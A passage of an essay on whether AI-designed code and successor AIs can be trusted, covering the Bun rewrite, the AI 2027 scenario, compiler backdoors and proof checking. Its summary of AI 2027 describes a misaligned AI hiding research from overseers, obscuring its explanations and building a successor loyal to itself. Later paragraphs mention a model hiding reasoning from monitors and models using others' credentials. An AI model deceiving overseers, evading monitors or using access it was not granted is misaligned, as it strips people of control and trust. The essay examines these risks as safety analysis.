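But Claude didn't give Bun a cleaner architecture. Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, and left most of the tidying for later. BestHub's *Claude Rewrites 1 Million Bun Lines in 6 Days*, a less authoritative account, reports that critics counted over 13,000 unsafe calls, compared with 73 in a similar project written purely in Rust. For each unsafe call, the programmers have to guarantee some of what the compiler would otherwise check. Sumner replied to the critics that Bun needs many of these calls to work with C and C++ libraries,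 and that his team would reduce the number to around 10,000.

Other evidence suggests that AI-written code can work without being easy to maintain. METR reported in August 2025 that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given 18 tasks from open-source projects, passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. None of its code was good enough to merge as it stood, usually because it lacked tests, was poorly documented or was untidy. GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, found that the share of changed lines that were copied and pasted rose from about 8% in 2021 to 12% in 2024, while the share that came from reorganising old code fell from about 25% to under 10%. AI assistants spread over the same years, but GitClear's figures don't show that the assistants caused the change. The models of late 2026 are also much better than those in either study.

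Bun was a far easier case than a neural network would be, because Claude had source code that people had written and organised, and a million assertions that defined success. A language model's weights have no such source code, and no test suite contains the right answer to everything a user might ask.

### A redesign that makes things worse

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which an AI succeeds in redesigning itself. The AI, a company's system called Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research. During training, the company rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks but could check its honesty only in narrow areas. As a result, Agent-4 is misaligned, and its motives are a "sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics".

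In the ending where the company races ahead, Agent-4 designs its successor and faces its own alignment problem, because it can't tell which of its drives are its real goals and which are mere urges or strategies. It puts the question off by building Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 studies tiny networks, turns them into efficient algorithms, finds out which techniques work on larger networks, and finally applies those techniques to itself. Much of Agent-5 is readable code, though very long and arcane.

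Agent-5 is more capable as a result. Ordinary training makes small changes that each reduce the error, so it can get stuck with a design that only a large change would improve. An engineer who understands the design can make that change, for instance by replacing rough arithmetic tricks with an exact calculator. Agent-5 also has no competing drives to interfere with what it does, and people eventually lose control. Its internals and motives are both clean, but it has the wrong motives. Agent-4 deliberately explains its research in confusing ways, so people cannot use the cleaner design to check the goal.

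*AI 2027* has another ending, in which the company slows down. Investigators discover that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding its results. They shut it down and use older models to build Safer-1, which has to reason in plain English. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. It is also misaligned, but people can read its plans. They watch how different training methods affect its reasoning, and use what they learn to develop a method that produces an aligned successor, Safer-2. The next model, Safer-3, is too advanced for people to read, so they rely on Safer-2 to read it.

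A scenario can't show how likely either outcome is, and the happier one depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that a model's written reasoning stays faithful to what the model is doing, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was already better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning from monitors. From Safer-3 onwards, people would also have to trust each model's account of the next. The scenario is most useful for showing that a successful clean-up can be a disaster if the AI chooses the goal and is the only one that understands the result.

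### Why trust a design from a system nobody trusts?

If people don't trust a kludge, they have little reason to trust a successor it designs, and reading the successor's code may not reveal its faults. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to alter a compiler so that it would add a secret password to the login program and copy the alteration into any new version of itself. A programmer could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong, because the fault would exist only in the compiled versions.

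Tegmark and Omohundro answer that AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". This works because checking can be far easier than finding. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A 40-bit proof is one of about a trillion possibilities, and splitting the problem into two independent 20-bit halves reduces the search to about two million. Real proofs are much longer, but the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. A checker for one widely used proof language, Metamath, is 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in an afternoon.

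A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to deceive someone, so the AI's motives don't matter at this step. Checking proofs is a much better defence than asking another copy of the model to review the work, since the copies may all miss the same fault. It still requires a checker and hardware that the untrusted AI did not design.

Some researchers doubt that proofs about such complicated systems will ever exist. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel, the AI researcher behind OpenCog, who is "quite unconvinced" that a provably safe AGI is feasible. He points out that a proof based on current physics might stop being relevant when physics changes. The paper also quotes the intuition that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is probably impossible. That may well be true of a trained network, but it is less convincing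 for code that people write together with its proof, as the seL4 team did, because they can choose a structure that makes the proof possible.

### What the proof has to say

The proof will cover only the requirements that somebody thought to state. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, since an empty list is in order. The missing requirement, that the output contain the same items as the input, is easy to add once someone notices. But nobody can write down every requirement for an AI that gives medical advice, runs a company's computers and helps to design its own successor.

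Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier specifications, such as one stating that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a computer would still meet that specification if an agent logged in with someone else's password, because the password is valid. OpenAI has caught its models using other people's credentials.

An untrusted AI could exploit such gaps on purpose, because many different programs can satisfy the same specification and the AI would choose which one to submit. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, but with an AGI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. This help brings back the circularity where it is hardest to remove, because no checker can confirm that a specification covers everything people want. A simple checker can confirm only that a program meets the specification it was given.

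People could test a specification by writing deliberately bad programs and seeing whether it rejects them. This would catch the empty list. It works best for a component with a narrow job, such as a sandbox or an access control system, where engineers can list most of the ways to cheat. A messy AI could build such components now, and people could use them to contain it, but replacing the AI itself would require a specification of good judgement.
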